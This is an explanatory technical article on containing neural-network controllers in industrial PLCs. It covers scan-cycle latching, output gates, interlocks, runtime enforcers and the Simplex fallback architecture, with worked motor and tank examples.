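# Containing machine-learned controllers in industrial automation: latched inputs, checked outputs and isolated execution

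## How an industrial controller works and where a learned controller enters

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a control program and drives actuators such as valves and motors, in a cycle that repeats for as long as the plant runs. PLCs operate water treatment works, refineries, power stations and assembly lines. The first PLC, the Modicon 084, dates to 1968, according to *SoK*, a survey of PLC security (López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, 2024). It replaced panels of relays, which are electrically operated switches. The wiring between the relays was the program, so changing the process meant rewiring the panel. The most common way to write PLC code is still Ladder Diagram, a notation that imitates relay circuits. An engineer can usually trace a ladder program line by line and explain why a valve opened.

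Nobody can do that with a neural network. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers adjusted in training, and reading them does not show what the network will command in a new situation. Containing such a controller means designing the system around it so that a bad command does limited harm. The measures covered here all depend on the PLC's cycle. They are holding the inputs fixed while the controller computes, checking its outputs before they reach the plant, and running it where it cannot interfere with anything else. Engineers developed most of them for faulty or hacked controllers, so much of the evidence comes from those cases and has to be applied to learned controllers with some care.

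### The scan cycle

*ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a paper on proving PLC programs correct, divides the scan cycle, one pass of the controller, into four steps.

1. Input scan: the controller copies the state of all its input modules into memory in one go.
2. Program execution: the program runs from top to bottom. It reads only from that copy, and it writes its results to a second area of memory and to internal variables such as timers and counters.
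3. Output scan: the controller copies the finished results to the output modules, which drive the actuators.
4. Housekeeping: the controller handles network traffic, updates its diagnostics and resets the watchdog, a timer that triggers a fault response when a scan runs too long.

The two areas of memory together make up the process image. Copying the inputs once and holding them fixed until the scan ends is input latching. Because of it, one scan behaves like a mathematical function. Write xₖ for the inputs latched at scan k, sₖ for the internal variables and uₖ for the outputs; then

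(uₖ, sₖ₊₁) = f(xₖ, sₖ).

Nothing that happens in the plant during the scan can change the result. Dantas and colleagues need this property for their proofs because it lets a verification tool treat the controller as a loop that takes in arbitrary inputs, applies f and checks the outcome. For containment, it is more useful that all the proposed outputs are in memory between the second and third steps, before any of them affects the plant. At that point, a trusted piece of code or hardware, called the gate, could accept, change or replace the outputs. This arrangement is called output gating.

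Scan cycles typically last between 1 and 100 milliseconds, according to Dantas and colleagues. The length varies because the program takes different branches and other work interrupts it. In an example from Siemens' S7-1500 manual *Cycle and response times* (2014), the cycle ranges from 7 to 12 ms. The delay from input to output is longer than the cycle. A signal that changes just after the input copy has to wait for the next copy, and then for the program to finish. With a 10 ms program and inputs and outputs on a network, Siemens' *Interpretation of the measured variable "PN reaction time" via process image* gives a delay of 12 ms at best, 20 ms typically and 26 ms at worst. This delay also applies to a learned controller inside the cycle and to any check placed after it.

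The watchdog guards against a scan that never ends. On the S7-1500 it expires after 150 ms by default, and an engineer can set it anywhere from 1 to 6,000 ms, as Siemens' *Cyclic program execution* explains. When it expires, the controller calls a block of code in which the engineer has programmed a response. If no such block exists, or if the scan is still unfinished after a second full interval, the controller stops. At the default setting, a hung program can therefore leave its outputs at their last values for 300 ms, or about thirty ordinary cycles of 10 ms. Further settings determine what a stop does to the plant. ABB's *Object*, a help page on configuring tasks, describes a watchdog that halts the whole application and can be set to reset the outputs to defined default values. The right default depends on the equipment, since "off" suits a conveyor but may be a very bad choice for a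 cooling pump.

The watchdog detects only lateness, so it does not stop a learned controller that computes a disastrous valve position in two milliseconds. On the Siemens controllers, the program can also restart the timer with a single instruction, so the watchdog limits how long untrusted code can run only if that code cannot issue the instruction.

### Departures from the simple cycle

Real controllers follow this picture loosely, and even the order of the steps varies. In Siemens' 2014 manual, the S7-1500 reads inputs, runs the program and then writes outputs. In a later edition, *Cycle and response times* (2018), it writes outputs first, then reads inputs and runs the program, so results leave at the start of the next cycle. On Beckhoff controllers, users can set when inputs and outputs are exchanged. A gate can work under either order, because the results wait in memory in both, but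 its designer has to know which one applies.

Direct access is a more serious complication because it lets the program read and write inputs and outputs immediately, without going through the process image, as Siemens' *SIMATIC Drive Controller* (2023) describes. A direct write also updates the process image, so that the next regular output does not overwrite the new value. But the value appears there only after the actuator has received it, which is too late for a gate that inspects the process image to block it. Anyone who relies on such a gate must therefore deny the learned module direct access.

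Most controllers also run several programs, or tasks, at different rates. Rockwell Automation's *Tasks* gives a limit of 32 tasks on ControlLogix controllers, with periods from 1 ms to 2,000 seconds. Higher-priority tasks interrupt lower-priority ones. On the Siemens S7-1500, the main cyclic program always has the lowest of 26 priorities. A signal from the plant can trigger a hardware interrupt, which runs its own code immediately. Siemens advises using these interrupts for only a few events, because heavy use makes timing hard to predict.

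Latching can fail without warning when tasks interrupt one another. ABB cautions that an input can change partway through a task if a higher-priority task interrupts it and triggers a new read of the process image, and that an output written by several tasks has no defined value. ABB's remedy is to copy the inputs into local variables at the start of the task and use only those copies. Siemens instead lets the engineer divide the process image into up to 32 partitions and tie each to a particular program, so that its inputs refresh just before the program runs and its outputs are sent just after. ControlLogix controllers freeze only the inputs of the safety task. They refresh ordinary inputs and outputs asynchronously with the program, as Rockwell Automation's *Determine When I/O Data Is Updated* sets out.

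Inputs that change between reads can cause two problems for a learned controller. Suppose a network reads a tank's level and then its inflow, and the inflow changes between the two reads. The network then computes a command for a combination of values that the tank may never have had, perhaps one unlike anything in its training. The level can also change after the network reads it but before the gate does, so that the gate approves a command using a different level value from the one used to compute it. An engineer can prevent both problems by latching a single copy of the inputs for the network and the gate to share, but has to set this up because the hardware does not guarantee it.

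The newest controllers are also less tied to particular hardware. Mouser's *How vPLCs Are Changing Industrial Control Systems* (2026), an article from an electronics distributor, describes virtual PLCs, which are control programs that run on ordinary computers. The operating system runs the scan as a high-priority task at fixed intervals. The task reads its inputs over a network, runs the logic, writes the outputs back and waits for the next interval. The scan still follows the same cycle, but its regularity now depends on the operating system and the network as well as on the controller.

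### What a learned controller is

An engineer writes the function f of an ordinary controller, while training produces the function of a learned one. The learned function is usually a neural network u = π(x; θ), where x is the measurements, u is the commands and θ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There are two common ways of finding θ.

Imitation learning starts from a record of how a skilled operator, or an existing controller too slow to run in real time, controls the plant. The record pairs measurements xᵢ with the commands uᵢ that followed. Training adjusts θ to make the total error Σᵢ ‖π(xᵢ; θ) − uᵢ‖² small. The learned controller tends to be good where the record is dense but is unreliable elsewhere. Small errors can carry the plant into states that are missing from the record because the demonstrator never made the mistakes that lead to them.

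Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The network tries commands, nearly always in a simulator at first, and receives a numerical reward after each step, such as product made minus energy used. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected sum of rewards over time. This can discover strategies that no operator would have thought of, but it can also exploit an error in the simulator or an omission in the reward. For example, if the reward doesn't penalize valve wear, training does nothing to discourage commands that wear out a valve.

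In both cases, training normally ends before the network goes to the plant, and θ stays fixed from then on. This makes the network easier to contain, because engineers can test and analyse it as a definite mathematical object.

### Four places for a learned model

The damage a bad output can do depends heavily on where the model sits in the control system. Beckhoff has documented its machine-learning products for controllers in some detail, and they illustrate the main options for placing a model, although most of the uses it describes are prediction and inspection rather than direct control.

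A learned model is most closely integrated with the controller when it runs inside the PLC program. Kauppila (2026), in *TwinCAT & Artificial Intelligence*, a slide deck from Beckhoff's Finnish subsidiary, presents two products that run models within TwinCAT, the company's control software. TF3800 runs classical models such as decision trees and support vector machines, and TF3810 runs a few standard types of neural network. An engineer trains the model elsewhere, exports it in ONNX, an open file format for trained models, and converts it to a binary file. The PLC program then calls it through a function block, a reusable unit of PLC code. Both products support only selected kinds of model, which they run deterministically on ordinary processors. The model's running time counts towards the scan, and a gate can check its output within the same cycle, but the model and the gate share a computer.

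Larger models can run on a nearby computer or on an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic these models use, and the PLC calls them when it needs an answer. Beckhoff's TF3820 is a server for this purpose. It runs in a separate process, accepts a much wider range of models and can use Nvidia graphics processors. Kauppila calls its execution "near real-time", a weaker claim than the one made for the products that run inside the PLC. Several controllers can share one server over a network. The PLC program sends a request and is notified when the answer is ready, so a slow model need not delay the scan, but the answer may be out of date. If the answer takes 30 ms and each scan takes 10 ms, the command is based on measurements three scans old. Engineers must also decide what the PLC does when no answer arrives.

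Kauppila lists all of these products as able to replace a model at run time, without recompiling the program or stopping the controller. This is convenient for maintenance, but it removes the advantage of a fixed θ, because what an engineer tested or proved about the old network may not hold for the new one.

A model can also sit above the PLC and supply setpoints, the target values that an ordinary control loop then pursues. For example, the model might set a target of 180 °C, while conventional code calculates how far to open the steam valve and can reject any target outside a permitted range. Beckhoff's *Unlock optimization potential even more easily with advanced AI functions* (2025) mentions similar uses, including adjusting feed rate or pressing force during production and turning a wind turbine to suit the predicted wind. In the slides' more detailed version of the turbine example,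 a model forecasts wind speed and direction 15 seconds ahead, with the goal of predictive control of the rotor and its blades. The builder can use either a learned model or a conventional program to turn the forecast into a target, but a learned model needs far more containment. This part of Beckhoff's range was also less finished, since its tool for building such forecasting models automatically had no release date in January 2026.

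Last, a model can act as a sensor. It takes an image or a signal and returns a label, which the PLC program treats like any other input. In one of Kauppila's examples, a model uses the motor currents of a machine that cuts and seals packets of instant noodles to classify each packet as good or bad. In another, a model predicts trouble in crystal growth, a process that takes more than 24 hours, a quarter of an hour ahead. The model issues no commands, and conventional logic determines how the machine responds to the label. This limits the kinds of harm the model can cause more than their severity. If the logic stops a press when the model reports a hand in the way, a wrong "clear" is as dangerous as a wrong command.

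### The safety system, and what it leaves open

Where a control failure could hurt people, plants already have a protection system separate from ordinary control, which might cut the power when a guard door opens or shut a valve when pressure climbs too high. The part of safety that depends on such systems working correctly is called functional safety, and its main international standard is IEC 61508. The standard grades each safety function by a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding, and ties each level to a band of tolerable failure rates. The level applies to the whole function, from sensor to actuator, so a highly rated controller does not by itself give a shutdown function a high rating. Protection and ordinary control can share a controller if their programs are kept separate. On Rockwell Automation's safety controllers, the safety program runs in its own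 task, which cannot contain ordinary programs. The task freezes its inputs when it starts and updates its outputs when it ends. If it overruns its watchdog timer, the controller faults and cannot recover by itself. An engineer can still map ordinary data into the task, which uses a copy taken when it starts, and this data could include a learned model's output.

A safety system of this kind overrides a command in the same way whether it came from a ladder program, an intruder or a neural network. It acts only when the plant is close to a dangerous state, usually by stopping the plant, and leaves everything else to ordinary control. A learned controller could therefore spoil a day's product or wreck a valve through overuse without ever tripping the safety system. A controller that regularly drove the plant to its limits would trip it far more often than the safety system's designers assumed.

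If nobody can vouch for the network, one safeguard is to have a trusted gate check every command before it reaches an actuator. Another is to keep a simpler, trusted controller ready to take over the plant when the learned one proposes something unacceptable. More cautious engineers would use learned models only for advice and leave every decision that moves the plant to a person or a conventional program. Some researchers instead try to verify the network itself by proving mathematically what it can and cannot do.

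## The case for checking every command before it reaches the machine

An engineer can check a command without understanding the network that produced it. A few lines of code can read the tank level and block a command to start the pump if the tank is empty. The check works the same way however well the network was trained, and it still works after retraining. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) makes the same argument about robots, where a separate safety mechanism intervenes before an unsafe action happens, regardless of how the main controller acquired its behaviour. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the learned controller in such an arrangement proposes actions, but its authority over the physical system depends on the check.

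The idea is familiar in industrial control. In Control Design's *How to bridge deterministic control and edge integration*, Aaron Dahlen, an engineer at the distributor DigiKey, describes "negotiated control", in which an outside computer may request an action but only the PLC can command the machine. A learned module inside the PLC can also be limited to making requests, and the scan cycle already provides most of what a gate needs to enforce that limit.

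### What the scan cycle provides

As before, xₖ stands for the inputs latched at scan k and uₖ for the outputs that the program, here the learned module, proposes. The gate computes vₖ, the outputs that actually go to the actuators:

(vₖ, mₖ₊₁) = g(xₖ, uₖ, mₖ),

where mₖ is whatever the gate remembers from earlier scans. An engineer who can show that g never returns a forbidden vₖ has bounded the module's commands without having to know anything about how it computes uₖ.

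When the module and the gate share one latched copy of the inputs, xₖ, an engineer who logs it can later reproduce every decision the gate made. The copy is slightly old by the time the outputs leave, because the plant keeps moving while the program runs. A tank level hardly changes in 10 ms, but a fast press can move far enough that the gate's rule needs a margin.

Writing the outputs at the end of the scan keeps intermediate values from reaching the actuators. A module might set a valve's output value to 90%, then recalculate and change it to 40% within the same scan. Only the 40% leaves the memory, so the gate checks one final set of outputs per scan.

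The gate can also check commands in combination, because they all leave through a single exit. Opening a steam valve and stopping a cooling pump may each be harmless alone, but doing both at once is dangerous. Separate checks on the valve and the pump would pass both commands.

However good its rules are, the gate can guarantee nothing about the plant if the module has another path to the outputs. The most obvious path is direct access, which bypasses the process image. Another program on the controller might also write the same output after the gate has run. The module might send a message over the network straight to a motor drive, change the limits that the gate uses, or send a neighbouring PLC a request to move an actuator.

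The gate also has to work from the controller's own record of the plant. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured what happens when a check uses a copy that lags behind. In their running example, a planner built on a language model takes about a second to decide to restart an assembly station's conveyor, and in that time an operator may pause the line to clear a jam. In the experiment, an emulated controller with a 10 ms scan held the state of the line and sent updates to a separate checking service. The researchers paused the line up to 200 ms after submitting a restart command. When only the service checked the commands, 567 of 1,100 acted on a paused line. When the controller repeated the check in the scan that executed the command, none did. In a version with OpenPLC, an open-source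 PLC program, about one in six commands acted on a paused line with the service alone, and none of 180 did with the controller's check added.

As D'Agati and colleagues point out, the zeros follow from the design, because a command checked in the scan cannot act on a state the scan has not read. The 567 is the real finding, although it depends heavily on when the pauses came, and the researchers chose those times. The controllers were all software, and in the OpenPLC version the "restart" changed a number in a register. Even so, the result is directly relevant to learned controllers that run on a nearby server, because a check on the server, however fast, can miss a change the PLC has already detected.

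### A motor over three cycles

A reversible motor shows what the cycle does by itself and what needs a rule. The motor has two contactors (heavy-duty relays), one for each direction. In a three-phase motor, the reverse contactor swaps two of the supply wires, so closing both contactors at once short-circuits the supply. Suppose a learned module controls one output for each contactor, both outputs start off, and the gate's only rule is to switch both off if both are on at the end of a scan.

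| Cycle | What the module writes, in order | Outputs in memory at the end | What reaches the contactors without the rule | What reaches them with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward on | forward on, reverse off | forward on | forward on |
| 2 | forward on, then reverse on | both on | both on: short circuit | both off |
| 3 | forward on, forward off, reverse on | forward off, reverse on | reverse on | reverse on |

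In cycle 2, the module sets forward and then reverse without clearing forward. Only the rule prevents a short circuit, because latched inputs and end-of-cycle writing would still let the controller send both commands to the contactors together. In cycle 3, the module again sets forward first, but clears it before setting reverse. The forward command never leaves the memory, with or without the rule. If the module had written directly to the output hardware, the forward contactor would have received a short pulse.

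Reversing starters usually also have a mechanical or wired interlock against this fault, and PLC programmers know the problem. Dale Peterson's *Its out top 20 secure PLC coding practices* (2021) gives running forward and reverse as an example of a pair that should never occur together. The list it announces, PLC Security's *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices V1.0*, advises programmers to make sure paired signals are never on together and to alert the operator when a physically impossible combination appears.

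The rule still leaves a problem in cycle 3. If each cycle takes 10 ms, the motor was running forward 20 ms earlier and has hardly slowed down. Reversing it now puts a large load on the motor and whatever it drives, even though the outputs in cycle 3 are allowed when checked alone. Instrumentation Tools' *PLC best practices validate and alert for paired inputs outputs* warns about this case, in which two outputs are never on together but switch so quickly that they damage the equipment. It suggests a timer that delays a restart after a stop. The gate needs memory to enforce this delay because it spans several cycles.

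### From range limits to rules over time

The weakest gate rule is a range limit, which needs neither memory nor measurements. If a valve may open between 10% and 80%, the gate replaces any lower command with 10% and any higher one with 80%. Wypior's *The Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices. Part 9* recommends that the PLC check operator-entered values this way, even if the operator's screen already restricts them, and the same reasoning applies to values from a network. The gate should also reject anything that is not a valid number. A failed calculation can return the special value "not a number", which makes every ordinary comparison false, so a check written as "reject if above 80" lets it through.

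A range limit still allows the valve to jump from 10% to 80% in one scan. A rate limit prevents this by restricting the change from one scan to the next:

|vₖ − vₖ₋₁| ≤ r.

The gate has to compare the new command with the last one it sent, vₖ₋₁, not the last one the module proposed. Otherwise the module could propose 100% twice in a row, and the second proposal would count as no change.

A rate limit can still let a valve move dangerously fast. With r = 2% per cycle and a cycle of 100 ms, a valve can go from fully closed to fully open in 100 / 2 = 50 cycles, or 5 seconds, with every command obeying the limit. On a long pipeline, closing a valve that quickly can cause a damaging pressure surge. If someone later shortens the cycle to 10 ms without changing r, the valve can make the same movement in half a second, so specifying the limit per second is safer. A smaller r would slow the valve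 but also delay closing in an emergency. An engineer can instead set different limits for opening and closing, or limit the total travel in any one minute.

Some equipment also needs limits on acceleration or on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. An acceleration limit on the command restricts (vₖ − 2vₖ₋₁ + vₖ₋₂)/Δt², where Δt is the length of a cycle, so the gate must remember the two previous commands. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) studies rules of this type on the state of the plant. It proves that, in general, a gate must remember exactly k past states to enforce a limit on the k-th derivative, so speed takes one, acceleration two and jerk three.

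Interlocks check combinations of commands, or a command together with the state of the plant. Examples are "never forward and reverse together" and "keep the pump off while the tank is low". These checks need very little computation. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) applies such rules to learned controllers of computer networks. Its rules come from an offline search for situations in which the controller performs badly. During operation, the system checks the rules against the current state and changes the proposed action only when a rule applies, which takes a few comparisons and a few kilobytes of memory. This is direct experience with gating learned controllers, though bad decisions in a computer network don't cause the physical damage they can cause in a plant.

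An interlock can miss an interruption that has already ended. D'Agati and colleagues also tried pausing the line and resuming it before the restart command took effect. An interlock in the controller's scan allowed 285 of 1,000 such commands because the line was running again, although each command was based on a decision made before the interruption. An operator might well want the planner to reconsider after a jam. To prevent this, they gave the line's state a version number that increased with every change. Each command carried the number that was current when the checking service last read the state, and the controller stopped all 1,000 commands because their numbers were out of date.

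The version number should track only the state that the command depends on. When it went up with every change in the controller, including changes to three fast-changing variables that the command did not depend on, between 37% and 100% of valid commands never ran. When it tracked only the line's state, the controller refused none of 800 valid commands. A gate for a slow learned model could use the same method, because such a model often works from measurements several scans old.

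### Enforcing rules over many cycles

The strongest command-level rules cover sequences of scans. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, developed a way to generate a gate automatically from such a rule. They intended it for controllers that an intruder has compromised. Their gates, which they call enforcers, are edit automata. An edit automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that sits between the controller and the plant, and its current state records whatever the rule needs to know about the past. It responds to each action of the controller in one of three ways:

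- allow the action;
- suppress it;
- insert a different action before it.

For the motor, a rule might require reverse to stay off for 500 scans after forward was last on. When the module commands reverse in cycle 3, the automaton's state shows that forward was on two scans earlier, so the automaton suppresses the command. The automaton can also insert a command when the controller omits a required one. If a rule requires a valve to close and the controller reaches the end of its scan without closing it, the automaton inserts the close command before the scan ends. If several safe commands are available, the enforcer picks one using a priority order fixed in advance. The next scan then starts with the controller and enforcer synchronized again.

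Earlier mechanisms could do less. According to Lanotte and colleagues, Schneider's truncation automata could only terminate the system at the first violation, and a PLC gate that McLaughlin proposed could block commands but not issue its own. Such a gate could not close a valve that the controller had left open.

Lanotte and colleagues prove two main properties of their enforcers. The notation ⟦e⟧ means the set of all sequences of actions that satisfy a rule e.

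- Soundness: whatever the controller does, the actions that get past the enforcer always form the beginning of some sequence in ⟦e⟧.
- Transparency: if the controller's own actions form a sequence in ⟦e⟧, the enforcer allows all of them unchanged.

Neither soundness nor transparency would be enough alone, because an enforcer could be sound by ignoring the controller and repeating one fixed safe sequence, or transparent by allowing everything. The researchers also prove that the enforcer never prevents a scan from finishing. They show that it never leaves the controller stuck, provided the rule allows the sensors the same time to settle as the controller does.

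Such a machine can enforce only some rules. Beauquier, Cohen and Lanotte showed in 2013 that a finite edit automaton can enforce a rule only if every loop in the automaton that recognises it passes through a state where the rule counts as satisfied. The 2021 rule language meets this condition because each rule covers a fixed number of complete scans and then starts again, so the end of a scan always provides such a state. The machine can therefore enforce "Close the valve within 50 scans of a request", but not "Close the valve eventually", because no finite delay breaks the second rule and there would never be a definite point at which to step in.

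The language can still express most of what an engineer would ask for, as these rules from a water plant show.

| Form of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| After A, B must happen within n scans | After a request to open the valve, close it again before the next tank can overflow |
| After A, B must happen in every one of the next n scans | When a tank is low, keep its pump off long enough for the tank to refill |
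| After A, B must not happen for n scans | When a tank is full, do not ask for more water |
| Only one of A and B may happen within n scans | Do not both open and close the valve within 10 seconds |

Engineers can combine rules with "and", but this steeply increases the computation needed to generate the enforcer. The computation grows in proportion to p·s^(c+1), where p is the number of different actions, s is the size of the combined rule and c is the number of times "and" appears in it. The engineer generates the enforcer once, before the plant runs.

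### The water-treatment test

Lanotte and colleagues tested their enforcers on three stages of the Secure Water Treatment system, a scaled-down version of a real plant. They simulated the tanks, pumps and valve in Simulink. Three OpenPLC controllers, running on Raspberry Pis, each managed one tank. Each controller had its own enforcer on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure for a specific job. The enforcer passed inputs from the plant to its controller before each scan and collected the outputs afterwards, so all signals between the plant and the controller went through it. The controllers were not machine-learned; they ran ordinary ladder programs that the researchers had deliberately compromised in five ways.

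Water flows from tank 1 to tank 2 through a valve. Tank 1's controller operates the valve, and tank 2's controller sends it requests to open or close it. The researchers began with one sensible rule for each controller: when tank 1 is high, its pumps must stay off; when tank 2 is high, its controller must keep requesting that the valve close; and when tank 3 is high, its pump must keep emptying it. With all three rules in force, tank 2 still overflowed when tank 1's controller stopped closing the valve, because no rule required that controller to act on the requests. The researchers then added a rule that the valve must close in the same scan as a request to close it. The enforcer inserted the missing commands, and tank 2 no longer overflowed.

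When tank 2's controller failed and stopped sending requests to close the valve, the stronger rule on tank 1's controller did not help, because it had no request to act on. Tank 2 overflowed unless its own controller also had an enforcer, which then sent the requests itself. The enforcer could do this because it received the tank level from the plant rather than from the controller.

Two of the faults made the valve open and close rapidly, which can wear it out. The controller that operates the valve caused one, and a stream of alternating requests caused the other. A rule on tank 1's controller against both opening and closing the valve within 10,000 scans, or 10 seconds, stopped the switching in both cases. In the first case, tank 2's water level had stayed within its normal range throughout, so an alarm on that level would have missed the fault. The last fault turned on a pump while its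 tank was empty, and a rule that kept the pump off after a low reading prevented it.

With suitable rules, the enforcers prevented the damage in all five cases. Graphs of how the simulated plant behaved in each case show that the mechanism can work on real controller hardware, but the results do not include a failure rate.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs assume accurate sensor readings. Lanotte and colleagues rule out false readings from the sensors or the network, and they warn that measurement noise could cause an enforcer to "correct" a controller that has made no error. Shared latching is vulnerable when this assumption fails. If a stuck sensor reports that an empty tank is half full, the learned module and the gate both use the same false value, and the gate will approve a command that runs the pump dry. Giving the gate its own second sensor would protect it better, although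 an engineer would then have to handle small differences between the two sensors' readings.

The enforcer must also be independent of the controller. Lanotte and colleagues require a physically separate device with no internet or USB connection, secure channels to the controller, and no changes to its rules while it runs. They base the rules on the plant's physics, not the controller's code, so a new version of the controller needs no new enforcer. This helps with learned controllers, which engineers may retrain often. A gate that shares a computer with the learned controller does not meet the hardware requirement, and its guarantee depends on how well that computer isolates the two.

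Lanotte and colleagues also assume that the controller finishes its scan in less than half the permitted time, so that if it does everything wrong, the enforcer can still carry out an entire safe scan in the time left. They say that fast enforcers can relax this limit, since the FPGAs in the test ran at 1 MHz while the controllers completed 100 to 1,000 scans a second. They also assume that a compromised controller never exceeds the permitted time, because an intruder would not want to trigger a shutdown. That reasoning does not apply to a neural network, which may overrun because a calculation took longer than expected, so the watchdog has to cover that case.

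Soundness carries over well to learned controllers because the theorem holds for any controller that the formal model can describe, whether an intruder or a training error produced the bad commands. But the model covers only a finite list of events, such as "tank high" and "pump on", whereas a learned controller may set a valve to 37.4%. An engineer would have to divide such values into bands, or use range and rate limits for the numbers and sequence rules for the on-off commands.

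Learned controllers may also propose forbidden commands far more often than ordinary ones. Intrusions are rare, but a poorly trained network might propose a forbidden command every few seconds. The enforcer would then choose many of the commands itself, to satisfy the rules rather than to make good product. The network's inputs should at least include the previous command that the gate actually sent, vₖ₋₁. Otherwise, the network could keep calculating as if the plant had obeyed a command that never arrived.

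### Legal commands that lead to a bad state

The main objection to checking commands is that most of the danger comes from the plant's state. A heater can add a permitted amount of heat in each of a thousand scans and still overheat the vessel. The motor in cycle 3 received a permitted command, and so did the rate-limited valve in each of its 50 cycles.

Sequence rules address much of this problem. A rule can impose a pause before the motor reverses, cap the valve's total travel in a minute, or require the heater to switch off after a set time. Because soundness applies to the whole sequence of actions, the check also blocks a violation spread over several scans, provided the rule covers those scans.

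The module can still do damage over longer periods. Lanotte and colleagues apply the rule against rapid switching to consecutive 10-second windows, so the module can open the valve in one window and close it in the next, making up to 8,640 changes a day. Two changes can even come in successive scans if a window ends between them. Rules covering longer periods need more hardware, because the number of states grows with the number of scans. The enforcers used 5% of the FPGA's resources for rules covering 1,000 scans and 13% for 10,000. With a 10 ms cycle, a rule covering one hour would span 360,000 scans. An ordinary timer could count the hour with less hardware, but someone would first have to realise that switching needs to be limited over that period.

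Missing rules are probably a bigger practical problem than short ones. Tank 2 overflowed while the enforcers applied every rule they had. D'Agati and colleagues found a similar gap when a program left out the condition that the line must be running. The checking service released the program's command after every pause until the researchers made the condition compulsory for all commands of that type. A learned controller makes such gaps harder to foresee than a ladder program does, because it may produce sequences of commands that nobody thought to forbid.

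The numbers in the rules are also hard to set, because they depend on the physics of the plant. To decide how long the valve may stay open, an engineer must know how quickly tank 2 can overflow, which depends on the flow in, the flow out and the starting level. If the rule uses a fixed number of scans, the engineer must choose it for the worst combination of these. The rule will then block many harmless commands on ordinary days, and if the engineer misjudged the worst case, it will also allow a harmful one.

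Cano and colleagues show why checking the current state may not be enough either. In their example, a car with limited braking drives towards a wall at the end of a road. A position near the wall is safe if the car is parked, but not if it is moving too fast for any permitted braking to stop it in time. In that case, the mistake happened several steps earlier, when no rule had yet been broken. Their algorithm finds such situations by working backwards from violations through a finite model of the system, ruling out every history from which no action can keep the system within its limits. A gate that only compares commands with a list of rules has no such model, so it cannot determine whether the plant can still recover from the next command, or which actions would bring it back.

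## The case for a simpler controller that can take over

A gate can check whether the plant will still be recoverable after a command if the recovery controller is specified. Suppose an engineer trusts a plain controller that runs a tank inefficiently but never lets it overflow. A learned controller can then run the tank for as long as the plain one could still take over in time. The Simplex architecture applies this idea by combining an untrusted controller chosen for its performance, a trusted fallback controller, and a rule that the gate uses to select which one runs the plant.

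### From plant upgrades to learned controllers

Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex for changing a plant's software while it runs. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory controlled by networked PLCs. Its research department had found a change that improved yield and quality, and shown that it worked on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it. The change to the ladder logic was small, but the technician who wrote the programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped the whole process.

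The usual protection against computer faults is to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote on their outputs. This makes upgrades harder. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the faulty output wins the vote. Sha and colleagues instead let the controllers produce different outputs, provided each one keeps the plant within the same requirements. They demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright. Audience members could insert arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran, and the researchers reported that the audience could improve the control but not degrade it.

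Sha presented the architecture again in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms, keeping the safety of one and gaining the features of the other. The argument doesn't depend on what is inside the new controller, so that controller can be a neural network. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still relies on a Simplex layer to protect the plant during operation.

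### The recoverable set

Write zₖ for the state of the plant at scan k, such as its levels, temperatures and valve positions, and wₖ for disturbances that no controller chooses, such as a change in inflow. The plant then moves according to

zₖ₊₁ = F(zₖ, vₖ, wₖ),

where vₖ is again the command that reaches the actuators. Let S be the set of states within the plant's limits, and let φ be the fallback controller. The recoverable set R contains the states from which φ can keep the plant within its limits from then on:

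R = { z₀ ∈ S : if vⱼ = φ(zⱼ) at every scan, then zⱼ ∈ S for all j ≥ 0, whatever the disturbances }.

R is usually smaller than S. The car that is still on the road but can no longer brake before the wall is in S but outside R.

The gate cannot correct a command the moment it turns out badly. It has to wait for the next scan's outputs. Write Reach(zₖ, uₖ) for all the states the plant could pass through between the latching of the inputs in scan k and the moment when the next scan's outputs take effect. The gate accepts the learned controller's command uₖ only if

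Reach(zₖ, uₖ) ⊆ R,

and otherwise sends the fallback's command.

The plant starts in R, and the gate accepts a command only if the plant will still be in R when the next command takes effect. If the gate refuses a command, the plant is therefore still in R when the fallback takes over, and the fallback can keep it within its limits.

### A tank with a slow valve

Suppose the level in a tank must not exceed 2.0 m. The level rises at 20 mm/s when the inlet valve is fully open and nothing flows out. The scan cycle T is 100 ms, and the valve closes at a steady speed in 5 s. The fallback controller's only action is to close the valve.

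Because the level may reach the trigger point just after the PLC has latched its inputs, up to 2T = 0.2 s can pass before the command to close leaves the controller. While the valve closes, the inflow falls steadily to zero, so the 5 s of closing let in as much water as 2.5 s at full flow. The fallback must therefore start closing the valve at

2.0 − 0.02 × (0.2 + 2.5) = 1.946 m.

A trigger at 1.98 m can be too late to prevent an overflow, because it leaves only 20 mm to spare and the level can rise another 54 mm after passing it, to 2.034 m. None of the commands leading to the overflow would have broken a range limit or a rate limit.

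An engineer who tested the 1.98 m trigger only with the valve half open would have approved it. In that case, the level rises at 10 mm/s and the valve needs 2.5 s to close, so the level rises a further 0.01 × (0.2 + 1.25) = 0.0145 m after the trigger and stops at 1.9945 m.

R therefore depends on the valve as well as the level. If L is the level in metres and a is the valve's opening, from 0 to 1, closing the valve takes 5a seconds at an average rise of 0.01a metres per second, so

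R = { (L, a) : L + 0.05a² ≤ 2.0 }.

A gate that uses both numbers can let the learned controller fill the tank to about 1.985 m through a half-open valve, whereas the fixed trigger would stop it at 1.946 m. Both results depend on the accuracy of the level sensor and the closing-time figure.

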